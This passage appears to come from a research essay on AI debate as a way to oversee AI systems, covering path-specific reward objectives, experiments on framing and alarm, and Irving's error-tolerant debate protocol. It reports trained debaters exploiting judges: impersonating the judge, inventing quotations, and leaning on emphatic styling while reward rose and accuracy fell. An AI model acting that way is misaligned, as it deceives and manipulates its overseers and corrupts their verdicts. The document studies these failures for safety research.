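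Where the interaction is large, the experimenter can still calculate a range for the effect through the inference. For example, a judge might rule a drug unsafe only when the inference and the feeling differ. If 20 per cent of judges attend to the deaths after "survive" and 90 per cent after "die", as before, at least 70 per cent must attend after one wording and not the other. At most 90 per cent do, which happens if everyone who ignores the deaths after "die" would notice them after "survive". So the effect is between 0.70 and 0.90. If "die" never makes anyone less attentive, it is exactly 0.70. That assumption seems reasonable for most judges, but someone who finds deaths upsetting might pay less attention to them after "die".

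*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies effects that avoid the conflict by using a second judge's attention for one of the two influences. In this example, the inference depends on the first judge's own attention, while the feeling depends on the attention of a "twin", chosen at random from similar judges who heard "survive". We then compare the verdict when the first judge hears "die" with the verdict when that judge hears "survive", keeping the twin unchanged. Each calculation uses only one value for each person's attention, so we can get all the necessary numbers from experiments.

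| Chance of an "unsafe" verdict | Share who attend: "survive" → "die" | Effect through the inference | Recanting-twin effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if inference and feeling differ | 50% → 50% | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if inference and feeling differ | 20% → 90% | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 + 0.4 for the inference + 0.3 for the feeling | 20% → 90% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The two effects match when the influences add together. In the first row, the twin effect is 0 in both models, so it misses the effect in model two. In the middle row, it falls outside the range of possible values for the effect through the inference. A twin's attention is unrelated to the first judge's, so the inference and the feeling often differ even before the wording changes, which never happens within one real judge. Using the twin effect as a reward would therefore train debaters on a different quantity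 from the one the designer set out to measure.

### Splitting the speech into components

Critics of path-specific effects have asked how anyone would block a treatment's influence on one state while leaving its other influences intact. Steen and Vansteelandt describe Robins and Richardson's answer, which is to divide the treatment into two components that normally occur together but could be changed separately by an experimenter. One component must act only through the state in question, and the other must not affect that state.

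A placebo-controlled drug trial follows this plan. Patients who take the drug receive its active chemicals and also know that they may be receiving treatment. Patients who take a placebo have the same knowledge without the chemicals, so comparing the two groups shows how much of the effect doesn't come from expectations. Researchers don't need to measure the expectations. The plan fails if patients can tell from side effects that they are receiving the real drug, because the chemicals then change their expectations too. Some trials reduce this problem with an active placebo, which imitates the side effects.

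An experimenter could try something similar with frames. They could use software to reword a debater's statement before the judge reads it, and tell the judge in a note whether the speaker originally gave the survival rate or the death rate. Combining each original wording with each displayed wording gives four groups of judges. Judges who read "ninety per cent survive" but learn that the speaker gave the death rate would draw the inference that goes with "die" and have the feeling that goes with "survive".

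This assumes that the note affects only the inference and the displayed wording affects only the feeling. But a note that mentions a death rate might also make judges feel the loss. The experimenter could use a neutral code for the two original wordings, but judges would first have to learn what the code meant, and seeing the code might remind them of the word "death".

Splitting the speech doesn't recover the path-specific effect if both components act by changing attention. In the example with two models, the inference and the feeling would still copy the same attention, so the verdict would be 0 in all four groups. The experiment would correctly show that changing either component of the speech leaves the verdict unchanged, but not what the verdict would be if the inference changed and the feeling did not.

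For training, the effect of a component of the speech may be more useful. Debaters can change the facts, wording and images in a speech, but they can't adjust an individual arrow in the causal model of a judge. A designer could reward the effect of adding a fact and withhold reward for the effect of adding a frightening image, and an experiment could estimate both effects without assuming how one judge would respond to two speeches at once. The labels "reasoning" and "bias" would then apply to the contents of the speech rather than to the judge's thinking. The designer would still need a standard for choosing those labels, and some components, such as a photograph of a patient with liver failure, might need a mixed label.

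## Running a debate when some labels stay disputed

When a photograph of a sick patient influences a judge, labellers may never agree on how much of that influence is reasoning and how much is bias, and experiments may not be able to settle the question. The developer still has to decide how to handle photographs in the next debate.

| Option | What happens to the photograph | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
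| Block the variable | its effect earns no reward, or software removes it | the judge may miss something true |
| Allow the variable | debaters use it freely | debaters may learn to exploit it |
| Change the debate | the judge sees it in another form, such as a plain description | the change also removes some information |
| Use a protocol without labels | it stays, but claims have to survive possible errors by the judge | many true claims fail |

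### Choosing between blocking and allowing

Suppose that verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time when the developer blocks photographs. When the developer allows them, verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time if debaters don't exploit the judge's fear, and 60 per cent if they do. If p is the probability that debaters exploit it, the expected accuracy from allowing photographs is

0.8(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.8 − 0.2p.

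This is above 0.7 only if p is below one half. The threshold depends on how much the developer could gain or lose. If exploitation reduced accuracy to 40 per cent instead of 60, allowing photographs would be better only if p were below one quarter.

For trained debaters, p is probably high. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Their judge was an AI model marking mathematics, so this prediction may not hold for human judges. Other experiments provide little evidence about p, because Carro and colleagues used debaters that hadn't been trained to win debates, and Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use.

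The developer could also test for exploitation on questions with known answers, then allow photographs only if debaters don't exploit them. With p at one half, a perfectly reliable test would raise expected accuracy to 75 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for either fixed choice. But the developer has to keep testing throughout training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a developer who saw only the rewards would have thought training was going well.

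### Side effects on a blocked variable

A path-specific objective blocks a variable by not rewarding effects that pass through it, but the photograph stays in the debate and can still alarm the judge. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive to influence a state is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

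A judge's chance of being alarmed may depend on the speech. The slower, clearer speech in the drug debate caused no extra alarm and scored 0.58. Suppose instead that the clearest facts about the drug are also frightening, so this speech raises the chance of alarm from 0.2 to 0.5. Its score under the objective is still 0.58, but real judges now rule the drug unsafe with probability 0.67. If the extra alarm is a bias, the verdicts are biased even though the debater had no incentive to cause the alarm.

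Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulated content recommender, where users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. A path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop this change, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because an accurate system shows people the same topics repeatedly.

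An agent can also exploit a change that it had no incentive to cause. In one version of the ice cream example, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then deliberately takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation desirable in many cases. It could be a problem in a debate, because a debater with no incentive to alarm the judge could still build its next speech around alarm that the previous one happened to cause.

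The developer also has to decide what level of alarm to assume when calculating the reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines. In a debate, these would be the alarm that a trusted plain speech would cause, the alarm that judges usually feel by that stage, or the judge's alarm before the speech. All three worked about equally well in the recommender, though the one based on a trusted policy did slightly better. The judge's earlier alarm is the easiest to measure, but it gives the debater no credit for alarm that the facts justify.

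One harmful side effect is enough to show that a state is unstable, whereas no number of harmless ones proves that it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues call stability an empirical matter and a matter of degree. A developer could train debaters with alarm blocked, then measure how alarmed judges become and how accurate their verdicts are. (In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, "stability" means something else, that small changes in the input probabilities don't change a debate's outcome.)

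### Changing what the judge reads or writes

A redesigned debate might separate the two influences, or at least take the choice of frame away from the debaters. For example, software could show the judge both frames by adding "and ninety per cent survive" whenever a debater says "ten per cent die". People who see both frames can still use relevant background, as they did in the basketball experiment. However, the judge no longer learns anything from which description a debater chose or avoided. The added words also weaken the debater's statement, even when the deaths deserve emphasis because the drug caused most of them.

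Showing a judge two things side by side doesn't always help. When Kenton and colleagues showed their AI judge two solutions to a problem at once, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one. The judge was choosing between solutions for reasons other than correctness. This is only a mild warning here, because comparing two descriptions of a single fact is different from comparing two solutions.

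A coin toss could instead decide the wording. In the earlier example of separate inference and feeling, judges ruled the drug unsafe with probability 0.34 after reading "survive" and 0.54 after reading "die". If a coin decides which wording the judge reads, the average is 0.44 whichever one the debater wrote, so the debater gains nothing from its choice, though each verdict still depends on the coin. Telling judges about the coin should stop them from drawing conclusions about the speaker from the wording, but some may overcorrect, as some people did when they learned the source of their mood. The method also discards any information in the debater's choice of words, and it works only where two wordings are equivalent, which "tripled the risk" and "killed two more patients" are not.

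Carro and colleagues balanced speaking order in a similar way. Their debaters wrote each round's arguments at the same time, and the researchers then swapped the order, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. Swapping stops an order effect from favouring one side across the whole experiment, but not within a single debate. Because the debaters write at the same time, they also can't answer each other until the next round.

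A more drastic change is to have a separate model rewrite both sides' speeches in the same plain style, to remove differences in delivery. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, when speeches were limited to 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language, and without a critic the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations. A rewriter that removed the bold type but kept an invented quotation might make the quotation more believable.

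Making debaters write in a fixed format, an alternative to rewriting their speeches, has worked badly. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to use numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly. They speculate that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics, a problem that a separate rewriter would avoid. Either method would hide tone and crispness, which UK AISI describes as clues to an expert's trustworthiness. The rewriter also has to decide what counts as delivery, which is part of the labeller's job and carries the same risk of bias.

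The last change would require the judge to write down reasons before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues similarly propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Their experiment didn't test this, because judges explained themselves only after the verdict. They cite courtroom research in which checklists and similar measures reduced variation between judges. But judges who vary less can still share a bias, just as the judge with low-variance scores was still biased towards danger.

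Kenton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the value of having a judge give reasons. They weakened an AI judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and it held up much less well against trained debaters. Letting the solver answer the critic made up for some of the weakness. The judge had also become worse at solving the problems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Written reasons also don't guarantee careful judgment. In training without a critic, the standard judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial.

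Asking for reasons also disadvantages judges when they know more than they can explain. A nurse who has to justify a well-founded unease in writing may replace it with something easier to state.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

A protocol without labels can be run without knowing why a judge went wrong. The simplest version uses several judges. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. As with panels of labellers, voting doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Discussion between judges can make their judgments worse. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, though the pattern reversed in diverse panels.

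In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, proposed a stricter protocol in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The protocol starts from a computation too large to run, typically a complete tree of arguments with a human answering the question at the end of each branch. Debate avoids running the whole tree, and the protocol is meant to keep debate safe when some of the human answers are wrong.

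1. The developer assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones.
2. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions, which may make up at most a fraction ε of the total.
4. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.
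5. The developer accepts the claim only if Alice still wins.

If the claim is false and Alice could win only because of the judge's errors, Bob can mark the questions the judge gets wrong and fill in the correct answers, so Alice loses. He can also replace correct answers with false ones, so some true claims fail. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

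For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case that a drug is unsafe needs three answers to all be in her favour, Bob changes one of them and wins. If she has ten reasons that are each sufficient and each depend on a different answer, he can change all ten answers, but she would win with an eleventh. If the conclusion follows the majority of 21 answers, all of them in her favour, Bob's ten changes leave her ahead by 11 to 10. Alice can therefore win with a true claim that has plenty of independent support, but not with one that rests on a single decisive trial.

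Bob's rule would usually be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Under the protocol, Cliff decides whether to reject each question and is reset every time, so he can't adjust his answers as he goes. The developer samples questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. If Cliff rejected none of 300 sampled questions, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that his rejection rate was below 1 per cent. Irving points out that Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees for debaters with limited computing power.

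*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* mentions the related idea of letting debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be biased. That would need a limit too, since a debater gains by blocking any question whose answer hurts its case.

### Which questions to count

An error rate means little unless the distribution of questions is specified. Irving notes that people may get only a small fraction of ordinary questions wrong, yet nearly all debate-induced questions might fall within that fraction. The developer has to choose a distribution twice, once for the assumption about the judge and once for Bob's limit.

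| Judge's errors are rare among | Bob's limit applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary questions | ordinary questions | safe, but Bob may be able to overwrite every answer in the debate |
| ordinary questions | debate-induced questions | unsafe, because the judge may make far more errors than Bob can correct |
| debate-induced questions | debate-induced questions | safe, but the assumption about the judge is much harder to defend |

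Irving notes that the developer can always find out which questions arise in debates by observing the trained debaters. The developer still has to assume that the judge answers them correctly. The questions may also change during training as Alice starts looking for arguments that Bob can't break, so an estimate made beforehand could be out of date.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai gave an example that fits the table's first row. The judge is an oracle that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can overwrite all of those. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the oracle, even though the oracle itself is perfect. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, but for debates about drugs it suggests that the protocol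 will work only if the evidence extends well beyond the few questions specific to the drug.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human error also depends on whether a judge is tired, rushed or manipulated. Irving's model leaves this out because the judge's answer depends only on the question and chance. The omission matters if a debater can choose how a question is worded. If a judge is wrong about 1 per cent of questions under each of five wordings, but about different questions each time, the debater can get a wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions. The developer would have to count each wording as a separate question or set ε high enough to cover the worst wording of each question.

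### Setting ε without known answers

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had written that assumptions about judges should be verifiable by experiment, but for many important questions, nobody has a correct answer to compare with the judge's.

One of the two approaches in Irving's reply is to compare the judge's answers with more accurate ones, which the developer can sometimes get by spending more, for instance on a team with greater expertise and more time. If the developer also knows the distribution of questions, which Irving concedes is hard, the comparison gives some idea of ε. Suppose the judge disagrees with the team on 4 per cent of questions. If the team is wrong on 2 per cent, the judge's error rate must lie between 2 and 6 per cent. But the team's error rate has the same problem as ε, and a bias that the team shares with the judge produces no disagreement.

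Irving's other suggestion is for the developer to raise ε until the protocol gets in the way of useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". The highest workable ε may not give enough protection. If it is 1 per cent and the judge is wrong on 3 per cent of questions, Bob can correct at most a third of the errors, and Alice has a reason to look for the rest.

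### Whether "error" still needs a standard

Irving's protocol doesn't need labels for alarm, length or framing, but it still relies on the assumption that each question has a correct answer. Without that assumption, we couldn't say that a judge errs on 1 per cent of questions. This is the accuracy standard, applied to the judge's answers instead of to the influences behind them. It requires much less than a full specification, because nobody has to know the correct answers or how the judge reached the wrong ones.

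For many factual questions, it is harmless to suppose that a correct answer exists. For example, a drug either shortens patients' lives on average or it doesn't. UK AISI's research agenda assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that people could in theory know, even if they can't see it immediately. The safety case sketch covers only questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgments. UK AISI lists contested values and biased judgment as separate obstacles to human supervision.

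Even on factual questions, better rules can solve only part of the problem. In another comment, Irving wrote that if people are systematically biased, the full computation may already be unsafe before anyone trains debaters to approximate it. His example was automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work." *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol and proves that it is instance optimal, which roughly means that no other protocol can do better on any particular problem without more assumptions about the structure of human judgments. Improving on it may therefore still require knowledge of how judges think.

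When the dispute is about values, two careful judges could disagree about how many deaths the relief of symptoms justifies without either being wrong, and then ε has no definite value. If the developer sets ε anyway, Bob can overwrite a judge's values as freely as he can overwrite a mistake. The developer could instead fix an exchange rate between deaths and relief before the debate, which would give the question a correct answer. But the people who disagreed about whether alarm is a bias would probably disagree about the rate too.
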